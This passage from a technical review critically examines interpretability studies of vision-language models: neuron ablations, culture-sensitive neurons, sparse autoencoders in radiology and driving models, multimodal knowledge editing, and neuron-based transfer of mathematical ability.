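| LLaVA-NeXT, all modules | 17.19 | 30.98 | 35.74 | 46.75 | 49.90 |
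| InstructBLIP, random | 5.13 | 8.15 | 8.57 | 14.85 | 9.91 |
| InstructBLIP, image encoder | 2.44 | 17.93 | 5.33 | 26.11 | 23.76 |
| InstructBLIP, Q-Former | 2.93 | 11.61 | 6.95 | 14.58 | 6.52 |
| InstructBLIP, language model | 6.84 | 12.13 | 9.62 | 7.80 | 11.98 |
| InstructBLIP, all modules | 8.00 | 24.84 | 12.77 | 29.04 | 26.58 |

The two sets of results are hard to reconcile for LLaVA-NeXT. Switching off the projector's driving neurons changes the final state by 0.0 per cent but raises the driving score from 20.6 to 24.2. An intervention that leaves the final state unchanged should not affect the answers, so the evaluation must be noisy or inconsistent.

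The original driving score of 20.6 seems more likely to reflect an inconsistency in testing than random noise. The four driving scores after ablation are 24.6, 24.2, 24.2 and 24.2, and the projector ablation leaves the other four scores unchanged. Perhaps Huo and colleagues measured the original driving score with slightly different settings. If the true original score is about 24.2, the driving neurons have almost no effect in LLaVA-NeXT.

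The satellite results have a similar problem. Ablating the satellite neurons in all modules shifts the final state by 49.90 per cent, exactly as much as ablating those in the image encoder alone. But the score is 42.1 when only the encoder's neurons are ablated and 38.5 when all of them are. Ablating the extra neurons apparently lowers the score by 3.6 points without shifting the final state any further, so even the largest fall in score among the 7B models is doubtful.

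Switching off LLaVA-NeXT's language-model neurons changes the final state by at most 0.10 per cent, compared with 6.84 to 12.13 per cent in InstructBLIP, which has a Vicuna of the same size. The neurons may be like D, which is almost never active, so zeroing them would change almost nothing. A fault in how the program applied the ablation could also explain the difference.

### Underused information or unimportant neurons

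Huo and colleagues conclude that neither assistant makes full use of domain-specific information. Switching off the chosen neurons changes the final state a great deal but hardly changes the scores, so they infer that the models leave much of the information in those neurons unused.

This conclusion assumes that a large shift in the final state means a large loss of useful information, which is not always true. If an ablation halved every number in the state, the shift would be 50 per cent, but the normalisation step before the output would undo the halving and the answer would stay the same. The formula also doesn't specify which token positions are included. Most positions in LLaVA-NeXT hold image tokens, and their states after the last layer have no effect on the answer.

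In both models, turning off the chosen neurons shifts the hidden states 1.5 to 3 times as much as turning off random ones, so the method does find neurons with an above-average effect on those states. But Huo and colleagues report the random control only for hidden states, and only for all modules together. They don't give accuracy with random neurons off. The fall in the satellite score from 42.5 to 38.5 suggests the satellite neurons are special only if turning off random neurons lowers the score less.

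A simpler reading is that the selected neurons matter little for answering the questions, because the method chose them by how their activity is distributed, without measuring their effect on answers. Other neurons may also carry the same information. A neuron can reliably indicate that a picture is a satellite image without affecting how many buildings the model counts in it.

Work on text-only medical language models gives this reading some support. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) found that a simple classifier could detect signs of hallucination in a model's activations. Random sets of a few hundred neurons often worked as well for detection as selected ones, and intervening on the neurons useful for detection was not consistently more effective than intervening on random ones. Information can evidently be easy to read from many neurons even when no small group of them controls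 the output.

Showing that a model underuses information requires finding information in its states that would have corrected a wrong answer. For example, a classifier trained on the hidden states might detect a tumour in images where the assistant says there is none. Huo and colleagues' ablations don't test this. The selected neurons may instead be mostly unimportant, which explains the present evidence at least as well as underuse does, especially in LLaVA-NeXT's language model, where they barely change the final state.

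### Image domain or dataset format

Each domain in *MMNeuron* is a single dataset, so any difference between the datasets can look like a difference between kinds of image. Huo and colleagues selected neurons by giving the models just the picture and the question. They added instructions on how to answer only for the evaluation, along with a description of the assistant's role in the car for LingoQA. The answer format therefore can't explain which neurons they selected, but it can affect how much an ablation lowers the score. For example, a neuron needed for writing a single option letter would matter for PMC-VQA but not for the other four datasets, whatever the pictures show.

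The wording of the questions could affect which neurons are selected, mainly in InstructBLIP. Its language model receives only 32 tokens per image, so a 15-token question makes up about a third of the input. A neuron that responds to common words in medical questions could be selected as a medical neuron without responding to any medical image. The question also goes into the Q-Former, so even the image tokens depend on it. LLaVA-NeXT is less affected because it uses far more tokens per image and processes them before the question.

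LingoQA also differs in that its questions come with several images. A neuron that responds to the start of a second image, or to an image that resembles the previous one, would look like a driving neuron. Huo and colleagues suggest that InstructBLIP has many driving neurons because it has difficulty with the language of the driving questions, but the number of images is an equally plausible cause.

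Researchers could separate these possibilities with fairly little work. Giving the model single LingoQA frames would remove the effect of multiple images, and asking the same plain question about every picture ("What does this image show?") would remove the effect of wording. If each domain had two datasets, a true medical neuron should be active on both medical datasets. Researchers could then select neurons on one dataset and ablate them on the other.

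This kind of confusion has occurred in research on text models. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* repeated an earlier attempt to find culture neurons with the entropy rule, using texts that differed in both culture and language. In Gemma-3-12B, the selected neurons overlapped heavily with language-specific ones, and the paper suggests that most of them are probably language neurons.

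### Testing the entropy rule with one question format

A better-controlled experiment looks at culture instead of image domain. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, used photographs and questions from 25 cultural groups, on subjects such as an Indian sweet made from sesame seeds. All the questions are in English and have the same multiple-choice format. For each culture, the team used half of the questions to select 1 per cent of the language model's neurons and the other half to test the effect of ablating them.

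They also switched off the neurons of every other culture, a comparison *MMNeuron* lacks. If neurons are specific to one culture, removing them should harm performance on questions about that culture but not on the rest. Besides the entropy rule, they tried a simpler one that measures how much more often a neuron is active for its highest culture than for its second-highest.

If the groups in the earlier table are domains instead of cultures, this margin is 0.27 for neuron A, zero for B and C, and almost zero for D. The rule therefore avoids both rarely active neurons and those shared equally by two groups. One weakness is that neuron E gets the highest margin, 0.35, although it is active most of the time in every domain.

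Average accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Model | Entropy rule, same culture | Entropy rule, other cultures | Margin rule, same culture | Margin rule, other cultures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.56 | +0.61 | −5.52 | −0.64 |
| Pangea-7B | −0.74 | −0.37 | −4.33 | −0.72 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | −4.43 | −4.44 | −1.39 | −0.63 |

Neurons selected by the entropy rule showed almost no cultural specificity in any of the three models. In Qwen2.5-VL, switching them off changed 4.64 per cent of answers about the culture they were selected for, compared with 4.66 per cent for random neurons. The margin rule worked much better in Qwen2.5-VL and Pangea, where switching off the selected neurons mainly damaged answers about the matching culture, so those two models seem to have culture-sensitive neurons.

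The LLaVA result is the most relevant to *MMNeuron*, because LLaVA-v1.6 is another name for LLaVA-NeXT, here with the language model Mistral instead of Vicuna. Switching off the neurons selected by entropy lowered accuracy by 4.43 points, against 0.50 for random neurons. Switching off the neurons selected for other cultures lowered it just as much, so the rule found neurons that matter for these questions in general, which a random control alone would not have revealed. The 4.0-point fall that Huo and colleagues found on satellite images could have the same explanation, and switching off the medical or document neurons during the satellite test would show whether it does.

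Zhao and colleagues also found that the selection rule affects which layers the selected neurons are in. In Qwen2.5-VL, a rule based on the difference from a neuron's average activity tends to skip layers 15 to 18, while the margin rule selects neurons more evenly across the middle and later layers. This is another reason to be cautious about inferring stages of processing from the neurons that one rule selects.

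### Medical, satellite and driving models since 2025

More recent work on specialised images has mostly turned from single neurons to the units of sparse autoencoders. Researchers now look for units that distinguish one X-ray from another, rather than units that distinguish X-rays from street scenes.

In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) studied MAIRA-2, which writes reports on chest X-rays. Like LLaVA, it connects an image encoder, here one for radiology, to a language model, the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 units on the output of a middle layer and had GPT-4o describe what activates each unit. GPT-4o then used each description to predict whether the unit would be active on new examples.

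Only 288 units (1.8 per cent) had descriptions that predicted their activity well, scoring above 0.75, where guessing gives about 0.5. Another 7,500 scored below 0.5. The clearest units include one for the placement or removal of chest tubes and one for the word "however" in a report. The method favours units related to text, because GPT-4o saw only text and the autoencoder used only the last of each X-ray's 1,369 image tokens.

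Bouzid and colleagues then tried to change the reports by adding a unit's output direction at every token. They tested well-described units on 7,906 X-ray studies and had a language model judge the changes. For the best unit, 11.3 per cent of reports changed only in the intended way. Changes to other content were more common than intended changes, and in about 35 per cent of cases nothing noticeable changed.

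Some of the unintended changes would be serious in a hospital. Strengthening a unit described as "immediate notification of findings by telephone" added a collapsed lung to one report. Even an intended change can make a report false. Strengthening the unit for fluid around the lungs made one report describe a small amount on the left side, though the X-ray was the same and the original report had ruled out such fluid, correctly or not.

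*MedSAE* (2025) applied the method to MedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP that matches images with text, and used the medical model MedGemma to name the units. The best unit's description, which mentions severe fluid in the lungs, identified the unit's images with an accuracy of 0.82. This shows that fairly detailed medical findings can be read from such a model, but MedCLIP has no language model that writes answers, so the findings cannot be traced any further.

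*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) compares sparse-autoencoder units in a driving model with the car's motion and what is visible, and tests whether changing the units alters the model's behaviour. This is a stricter standard than activity on LingoQA, because the car's motion varies between driving scenes while the dataset stays the same.

*What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) studied location encoders, which turn a place on Earth into a vector. Some units respond to recognisable things, such as farmland and deserts in the Middle East and the Horn of Africa. But some of the units that respond most consistently to one kind of picture encode visual faults in satellite images around Greenland. A search for satellite neurons could easily select units like these, and they would pass a test of selectivity, even though they respond to flaws in the dataset rather than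 to what the images show.

Indirect evidence also suggests that medical images need their own units. *NeuronEye* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the everyday photographs of VQAv2 and used groups of its units to guide an assistant towards the relevant parts of a picture. This helped with questions about details and spatial relations, but lowered accuracy on a set of medical questions from 65.30 to 63.10 per cent, and by 2.80 points on diagnosing disease. *NeuronEye* attributes the loss to missing medical concepts. Training the same system on medical images would test this explanation, because the loss should disappear if it is correct.

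## Whether a fact uses different neurons when asked by text and by image

In 2026, Fu and colleagues asked about the same fact with an image and in text alone, after finding that some edited facts changed back when they removed the image. In their opening example, they use a photograph of the band Aventura to change a model's answer about the band's genre from bachata to rock. The model then answers "rock" when shown the photograph, but can go back to "bachata" when the question only names the band. Fu and colleagues conclude that these models store a fact in separate places for text and for images.

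### One rabbit, three questions

One of their examples is the Angora rabbit. They asked for its country of origin in three ways:

- **Name question:** "What is the country of origin of the Angora rabbit?", with no picture.
- **Picture question:** a photograph, with a question about "the rabbit in the photo".
- **Combined question:** the photograph, with a question that names the Angora rabbit.

For each form, they ranked the language model's neurons by contribution score at the last position of the question, as in the caption edits, and kept the top 50, 100 or 1,000.

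In LLaVA-1.5 7B, the same neuron in layer 24 ranks first for the name question and the combined question, and it promotes "country" and "nations". For the picture question, the top neuron is in layer 28 and promotes "Norwegian" and "Turkish". All four words relate to the question.

InstructBLIP's top neuron for the name question promotes "England" and "Australia". For both questions with a photograph, its top neuron promotes "golf", "hole" and "courses". A neuron that promotes golf words seems unlikely to store a rabbit's country of origin, so the neurons selected for InstructBLIP's picture questions may have little to do with the fact.

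### How much the neuron sets overlap

Fu and colleagues report these average similarities between the sets, where 1 means identical:

| Model | Neurons per set | Name and picture | Name and combined | Picture and combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 50 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.913 |
| InstructBLIP | 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.930 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 50 | 0.565 | 0.685 | 0.676 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1,000 | 0.477 | 0.611 | 0.604 |
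| Qwen-VL | 50 | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.487 |
| Qwen-VL | 1,000 | 0.275 | 0.326 | 0.415 |

The overlap between text and image neurons in LLaVA is 0.565, which the paper calls "remarkably low" even though it is more than half. The paper doesn't define the similarity measure. If it is the share of neurons in common, the two sets of 50 have about 28 in common. If it is intersection over union, they have about 36.

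Only InstructBLIP has nearly separate sets of neurons for text and image questions, and even these overlap more than expected by chance. Two random sets of 1,000 from the 352,256 neurons in a Vicuna model of this size would share about three neurons on average, while InstructBLIP's sets share at least 22.

InstructBLIP's results also don't fit the idea of two stores very well. The combined question names the rabbit, so the model could look up the fact as it does for the name question. But the combined set is almost identical to the picture set and shares almost no neurons with the name set. Apparently the set depends mainly on whether there is a picture, and little on how the question identifies the rabbit. Fu and colleagues take this to mean that the picture dominates the search for the fact. It could equally mean that any picture changes which neurons are active at the last position.

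Asking the name question with a photograph of a bus would help distinguish these explanations, as would comparing the picture sets for different facts. If the sets for the Angora rabbit and for Aventura also overlap by 90 per cent, those neurons reflect the type of input rather than the fact. Fu and colleagues report neither control.

The layers containing the selected neurons also differ between models. In InstructBLIP, the name question mostly selects neurons in deep layers, while the two questions with a picture select more neurons in shallower layers. In LLaVA and Qwen-VL, all three questions select mainly deep layers. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to InstructBLIP's Q-Former, which combines the image and question before the language model, whereas in LLaVA they are combined within the language model. That may be right, but a neuron's position in a deep layer doesn't show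 that it stores a fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that in the text model BERT, neurons selected for grammar are in the same top layers as those selected for facts.

### Editing the two sets in turn

Fu and colleagues developed an editing method called DECODE, which changes both sets of neurons:

1. Select the top neurons for the name question and for the picture question. They used 40 for each question in LLaVA and Qwen-VL, and 20 in InstructBLIP.
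2. Add an adjustable vector to the output row of each neuron in one set, and train these vectors on the matching question.
3. Keep the result, then do the same with the other set and the other question.

LLaVA did better when they edited the text neurons first, and InstructBLIP when they edited the image neurons first. Each stage minimises the loss

$$L=-\ln P'(o^*\mid X)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P'(\cdot\mid X)\,\Vert\,P(\cdot\mid X)\big).$$

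$X$ is the question, $o^*$ is the new answer, and $P$ and $P'$ are the model's predictions before and after the edit. The first term is the target loss, which falls as the new answer becomes more likely. The second is the locality loss, which penalises changes to the model's other predictions. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.6 for LLaVA and Qwen-VL and 0.2 for InstructBLIP.

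As printed, the two loss terms conflict, because the locality loss also penalises changes to the old answer to the question being edited. Suppose the original model gives the new answer a probability of 1 per cent. With $\lambda=0.6$, the total loss is lowest when the edited model gives it a probability of about 40 per cent. But training in LLaVA is supposed to continue until the target loss for text falls below 0.3, which corresponds to a probability of 74 per cent, or until it has run for 200 steps.

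FiNE avoids this conflict because Pan and colleagues compare the predictions only at positions before the answer, where the model is still processing the question. Fu and colleagues' program probably does the same, since they acknowledge using FiNE's code and DECODE usually succeeds.

### What happens when the picture is gone

The test facts are deliberately false. For example, one edit gives the wryneck, a small woodpecker, the scientific name of a different bird. The next table shows how often each method produced the new answer exactly, and how similar the answers to unrelated questions were before and after editing. (The columns follow the order of the main results. For DECODE in InstructBLIP, another table in the paper swaps the two similarity scores, which differ by less than a point.)

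| Model | Method | New answer, name question (%) | New answer, picture question (%) | Unrelated text answers, similarity | Unrelated picture answers, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Fine-tuning | 98.2 | 99.4 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| InstructBLIP | SERAC | 28.1 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| InstructBLIP | FiNE | 68.3 | 86.5 | 40.1 | 48.8 |
| InstructBLIP | DECODE | 96.3 | 91.7 | 46.1 | 45.5 |
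| LLaVA-1.5 | Fine-tuning | 99.7 | 100.0 | 21.1 | 20.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | SERAC | 26.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | FiNE | 92.7 | 97.0 | 28.0 | 34.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | DECODE | 94.5 | 91.1 | 54.3 | 55.8 |
| Qwen-VL | Fine-tuning | 98.2 | 98.8 | 0.7 | 7.0 |
| Qwen-VL | SERAC | 27.8 | 99.8 | 96.2 | 97.9 |
| Qwen-VL | FiNE | 79.8 | 92.3 | 18.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen-VL | DECODE | 92.7 | 97.6 | 68.5 | 93.9 |

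SERAC has by far the largest gap, but this is not evidence about neurons because SERAC doesn't change the model's weights. It stores each edit in a separate memory and uses a classifier to determine whether a question concerns one of those edits. If the classifier doesn't connect "Aventura" with a stored photograph of the band, the model answers as it did before the edit.

Fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights without first selecting neurons, has almost no gap. But it also damages unrelated answers, most severely in Qwen-VL. A model that gave the new answer to every question would get perfect scores in the first two columns and very low ones in the last two. The fine-tuning result therefore doesn't prove that the edit went through a shared store of facts, but it does show that a successful edit made with a picture can persist when the question is asked without the picture.

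That leaves FiNE as the fairest test of the idea. Without the picture, its score falls by 18 points in InstructBLIP, 12 in Qwen-VL and 4 in LLaVA. The drops get smaller as the overlap between the two sets of neurons increases, from InstructBLIP with the lowest to LLaVA with the highest. This is the best evidence for Fu and colleagues' account, though it comes from only three models. However, FiNE still gets 68 per cent of name questions right in InstructBLIP, where the two sets have almost no neurons in common, and this is hard to explain under their account.

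DECODE clearly narrows the gap in InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL. In LLaVA, it scores less than 2 points higher than FiNE on name questions and 6 points lower on picture questions, and its main advantage there is less damage to unrelated answers. Still, similarity scores of about 45 to 56 in two of the three models are hard to reconcile with Fu and colleagues' description of the method as having "surgical precision".

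### What the other methods trained on

DECODE trains on the name question and the picture question, and the test uses both. Fu and colleagues don't state exactly which questions the other methods trained on, and the README of their released code documents scripts only for DECODE. FiNE and fine-tuning probably trained only with pictures, because Fu and colleagues call the picture results the "multimodal training setting" and describe existing methods as usually optimised on multimodal input.

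If this is right, DECODE has an advantage over FiNE because it trains on a second question, regardless of whether it finds the right neurons. A fair comparison would run FiNE twice, once for each form, and would also run DECODE's two stages on random neurons.

Fu and colleagues compared different sets of neurons. When they edited the union of the text and image neurons, the same neurons that DECODE changes, the average score over all the success and similarity measures was 65.6 in LLaVA and 66.6 in InstructBLIP. DECODE scored 78.5 and 75.7. Since the neurons were the same, the improvement must come from how DECODE trains them.

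### Edits made with only one kind of question

DECODE's intermediate results allow a more direct test. If a model stores a fact separately for text and images, editing with picture questions alone should leave the answers to name questions mostly unchanged. Fu and colleagues measured both after each stage:

| Model and order | After first stage: name question (%) | After first stage: picture question (%) | After both stages: name question (%) | After both stages: picture question (%) |
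|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, text first | 88.7 | 60.7 | 86.8 | 84.0 |
| InstructBLIP, image first | 86.7 | 84.0 | 96.3 | 91.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, text first | 65.9 | 25.8 | 94.5 | 91.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, image first | 63.9 | 88.5 | 93.5 | 93.8 |

InstructBLIP's two sets of neurons overlap by about 2 per cent, yet editing with picture questions alone produces the new answer to 86.7 per cent of name questions, slightly more than for picture questions. LLaVA's sets overlap by about half, but the same kind of edit works for 88.5 per cent of picture questions and only 63.9 per cent of name questions. High overlap is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for an edit to carry over.

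The InstructBLIP result is weakened by the fact that the scores after an image edit alone are nearly identical to those after a text edit followed by an image edit, including on reworded and unrelated questions. The 86.7 per cent figure is still valid for an image edit alone if the image stage started from the unedited model both times, but not if someone entered the results of the two-stage edit in both rows.

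LLaVA has no such coincidence. After the text stage, it gives the new answer to 65.9 per cent of name questions. The image stage, which trains only on pictures, raises this to 94.5 per cent, so image edits affect answers to text questions in LLaVA too.

The model also doesn't always give the old answer when an edit fails. In one published example, Fu and colleagues edit the common name of a plant to "Rydberg's penstemon". After the image stage alone, the model answers the text question about the name with "Rydsack", and a reworded version with "Ryds poydm Stephen". These look like fragments of the new name, so the edit has changed the answers to the text questions without making them correct.

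### Different wording can also change the neurons

The name question and the picture question also differ in wording. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, showed that in text-only models wording alone can greatly change which neurons are found to be important. They asked for the same fact in several ways, found the important neurons for each version, and measured what share of them appeared for more than one version. In LLaMA-3 8B, three methods of finding neurons all classed 77 per cent of facts as inconsistent, and for these facts the share averaged only about 3 per cent.

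Edits also carried over poorly to reworded questions. When Chen and colleagues tried to erase an inconsistent fact by zeroing the neurons for one wording, they succeeded on 34 per cent of the original questions but only 4 per cent of the reworded ones. They conclude that the neurons depend on the question, and that attention helps to select them. The reasoning applied to pictures and names would instead imply that LLaMA-3 has a separate store for each way of asking a question.

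DECODE's results also suggest this. Rewording the name question lowers DECODE's success rate by 8 to 13 points, about as much as removing the picture lowers FiNE's in Qwen-VL.

The contribution score makes such effects more likely because it uses activations at a single position. If the model is about to start a full sentence after the name question but a one-word answer after the picture question, neurons that promote "Turkey" could be active at the last position of the picture question but only several words later for the name question. A control could use identical wording, ask for a one-word answer, and add a blank picture to the name question. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MC-MKE*, already use a black picture for text questions, and found that the kind of picture hardly affects accuracy on them.

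### Different neurons with the same function

Even with perfect controls, two different sets of neurons could do the same job. Nikankin and colleagues found this when they swapped parts of text and image circuits, using tasks that included recalling facts about people and landmarks. At the last position, where Fu and colleagues read their contribution scores, the two circuits shared on average only 38 per cent of their components after correction for chance, but swapping them there had little effect on performance.

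Redundancy also occurs in text models. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) describes earlier work on "degenerate" knowledge neurons, separate groups that can each express the same fact. An edit to one group could therefore fail when another group supplies the answer. This resembles what Fu and colleagues propose, except that these groups need not correspond to text and images.

### Whether the model recognises the picture

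A simpler explanation for many failed edits is that the model can't identify what the picture shows. If LLaVA can't recognise Aventura, an edit can still make it answer "rock" when given this photograph. But there is no reason for its answer to change when the question names the band, because the model never connected the photograph with that name.

Vision-language models often fail to recognise things in pictures. Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, tested models on about 1,000 culture-specific things, such as regional dishes and instruments. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 could describe 82.8 per cent of them from their names, but scored only 43.1 per cent on recognising them in pictures. Teaching models to recognise these things usually worked but rarely helped them recall in text what the things look like.

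*MC-MKE* found a similar gap between a name and the facts that go with it. Zhang and colleagues edited models to recognise a different person or thing in a picture, then asked a question about the picture that required a fact about the new identity. When they made the edit by fine-tuning InstructBLIP's language model, InstructBLIP gave the new identity in 98.5 per cent of cases but the matching fact in only 9.1 per cent.

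Fu and colleagues don't report checking whether the models recognised the pictures before editing. Some of the pictures may also be wrong. One published case asks about the Altamira oriole, but its picture file is named after Clark's nutcracker, and another asks about the common yellowthroat, but its picture files are named after the eastern bluebird. The team's human reviewers rated 95.3 per cent of sampled picture questions accurate, so such errors are probably uncommon.

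*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) controlled for recognition by discarding every question for which the model misidentified the picture. LLaVA-1.5 7B still answered only 19 per cent of the remaining questions correctly, while the text-only LLaMA-2 answered 30 per cent correctly when given the name. Text models used early feed-forward blocks at the name's position and later layers at the last position. For pictures, LLaVA used only the later layers. Simple classifiers could reliably identify the pictured object only from LLaVA's middle-to-late layers, so the model apparently recognises the object too late to use the early blocks.

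Venhoff and colleagues took questions that a text model had answered correctly and the matching LLaVA-type model had got wrong, and copied the outputs of the text model's early blocks into the LLaVA-type model. This corrected 35 per cent of the answers on average, compared with 16 per cent when they copied the outputs to random positions. The experiment shows that LLaVA's later layers can use a fact that arrives in the form text normally provides. The copied outputs may already contain the answer, so we can't conclude that LLaVA still has the fact in its own early blocks.

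Fu and colleagues are therefore probably right that names and pictures take partly different routes through LLaVA. But different routes can lead to the same stored fact, and not all models have this difference. Venhoff and colleagues found that names and pictures use the same early and late parts of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, and that these models lose little or no accuracy when given a picture instead of a name. It would be informative to repeat the edits in these newer models, using only pictures they recognise and training only on picture questions. If the new answers still disappeared when the picture was removed, the case for separate stores would be much stronger.

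## Reusing and retraining selected neurons

Fu and colleagues found that some assistants use largely different neurons for a text question and a picture question about the same fact. In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues paired vision-language models with text-only models trained for mathematics or reasoning, and found a great deal of overlap between the neurons each pair used. They then used the shared neurons to transfer ability from the text-only model to the vision-language model. In *MNAFT*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) retrained selected neurons to improve an assistant's translation of text in pictures. Both groups treat an improved model as evidence that they chose the right neurons.

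### Which neurons the two models share

Cui and colleagues use "neuron" for a single row or column of a weight matrix. They include the attention matrices that produce queries, keys and values as well as the feed-forward blocks. (Attention compares one token's query with another token's key to decide how much of the other token's value to bring in.) They selected neurons as follows:

1. Give the text model school mathematics problems, and give the vision-language model geometry problems with diagrams. Each input also contains the model's own written solution.
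2. Estimate each neuron's importance by how much the output of its layer changes when its weights are zero.
3. Keep the neurons whose effect exceeds a threshold on every problem.
4. Check which positions, such as neuron 188 in layer 20, are on both models' lists.

For a feed-forward neuron, the second step multiplies the size of the neuron's activation by the length of its output row. This product does not reflect which words the neuron promotes.

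| Vision-language model | Text model | Neurons on both lists | Share of all neurons on either list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4,703 | 74.5 |
| Idefics3-8B | DeepSeek-LLaMA3-8B | 5,069 | 71.5 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | Qwen2.5-3B, trained on mathematics | 2,967 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-3B, trained on mathematics | 2,645 | 68.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | DeepSeek-LLaMA3-8B | 5,146 | 48.0 |

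Cui and colleagues don't report how much overlap to expect by chance, but we can estimate it for the first pair. The two lists have 5,370 and 5,645 neurons, out of about 1.2 million candidates in a Qwen2.5 model of this size. Two random lists of these sizes would share about 25 neurons, or 0.2 per cent of the union.

That baseline is too low, because most of the shared neurons are attention keys, and Qwen2.5-7B has only 512 key units per layer, or 14,336 in total. If both lists contained only randomly chosen key units, they would share about 2,100, or 24 per cent of the union. The measured overlap of 74.5 per cent is still far higher than chance would produce.

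Shared weights are a much better explanation. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, since shuffling them along with their weights doesn't change what the network computes. There is therefore no reason for two models trained separately from scratch to use the same positions for the same job. The positions match here because both models in a pair descend from the same or a closely related text model. Cui and colleagues list LLaMA 3 8B as the basis of both LLaVA-NeXT and its partner, yet they suggest "universal inference units" partly because the two overlap despite supposedly having different language models.

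Neurons often keep much of their function and importance after fine-tuning, though the amount varies by model. In *Flash Interpretability* (2025), 75.4 per cent of one type of feed-forward neuron in Llama 3.1 8B still promoted the same top token after instruction tuning. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) found high overlap between the small sets of especially influential neurons in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, but much less in Gemma 3. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports median correlations of 0.97 and 0.85 between neurons' importance before and after supervised fine-tuning in two models.

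The selection rule makes a large difference, however. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) chose 200 neurons for each of three narrow tasks by contrasting pairs of prompts. Base and instruction-tuned models shared only 17 to 58 of the 200, or 4 to 17 per cent of the union. Cui and colleagues' rule doesn't contrast prompts and selects only neurons that have a large effect on every problem, so it should favour generally influential neurons of the kind that survive further training.

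An overlap of 70 per cent is therefore roughly what one might expect from two models derived from the same one. It does show that training on images left most of the influential units in place. One would need to repeat the selection with film reviews or recipes, and see whether the overlap falls, to connect it with multi-step inference.

### Neurons for inference or for everything

The ablation results suggest it would not fall much. Because every score dropped to zero without the shared neurons, Cui and colleagues conclude that these neurons are "both necessary and specific" to inference. But one benchmark, POPE, asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, which need hardly any multi-step inference. A model that guessed would get about half right, so a score of zero means the model no longer gave usable answers.

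Cui and colleagues also amplified single neurons and had GPT-4o judge whether the words that became frequent were mathematical. By this measure, 96.3 per cent of the neurons in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 80.4 per cent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B are linked to mathematics. The models were solving mathematics problems, so numbers and operators would have been frequent anyway. Some of the published examples, such as a neuron for "the" and number words and another for closing brackets and full stops, look more like general language neurons.

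### Passing ability through the shared neurons

The transfer needs no training. For each weight matrix, Cui and colleagues subtract the vision-language model's weights from the text model's. They approximate this difference with a low-rank matrix, which keeps only its few strongest directions, and set it to zero outside the shared neurons. They then add a fraction of the result to the vision-language model:

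$$\widetilde W=W_{\text{vision}}+\beta\,M\big(\Delta^{(r)}\big),\qquad \Delta=W_{\text{text}}-W_{\text{vision}}.$$

Here $\Delta^{(r)}$ is the approximation with $r$ directions, $M$ keeps the shared neurons, and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. Leaving the approximation aside, if a weight is 0.3 in the vision-language model and 0.5 in the text model, $\beta=0.5$ changes it to 0.4. The image encoder does not change.

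The scores before and after the transfer were:

| Model | MathVista, solving step by step | ScienceQA | MMMU-Pro, questions shown as images | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 52.6 → 55.2 | 52.5 → 75.1 | 1.8 → 7.0 | 87.2 → 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.8 → 53.3 | 54.5 → 55.4 | 11.6 → 17.9 | 86.2 → 86.5 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 60.4 → 60.6 | 97.4 → 97.3 | 0.0 → 18.6 | 90.8 → 90.7 |
| Idefics3-8B | 50.1 → 50.4 | 25.9 → 40.5 | 8.4 → 9.7 | 86.0 → 84.9 |
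| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 35.8 → 36.5 | 74.4 → 74.6 | 5.1 → 5.1 | 87.2 → 87.5 |

The largest gains start from implausibly low baselines. Most MMMU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would give about 10 per cent, yet InternVL2.5 starts at zero. Idefics3 starts at 25.9 per cent on ScienceQA, where guessing would give roughly 40 per cent. These models probably gave answers in a form the scoring program could not read, and the transfer may have fixed that instead of improving their reasoning. The gains on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, are more believable, but only the two Qwen models gain more than a point.

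The low-rank step doesn't seem to matter much either. Cui and colleagues tried three other ways of merging the shared neurons of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, including simply averaging the weights. All three scored higher than the original method on ScienceQA and on MathVista's solution score, but lower on MMMU-Pro.

They do not report testing transfer through an equal number of random neurons, which would be the natural control. Other researchers have transferred mathematical ability without selecting neurons. *Bring Reason to Vision* (2025) merged a mathematical text model's weights into a vision-language model. Masking out layers then hurt performance on visual mathematics questions more than it had before the merge, whichever layers were masked. This suggests that the added ability was spread through all the model's layers. *Can MLLMs Absorb Math Reasoning Abilities from LLMs as Free Lunch?* (2025)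 selects weights, but by how similar they are in the two models.

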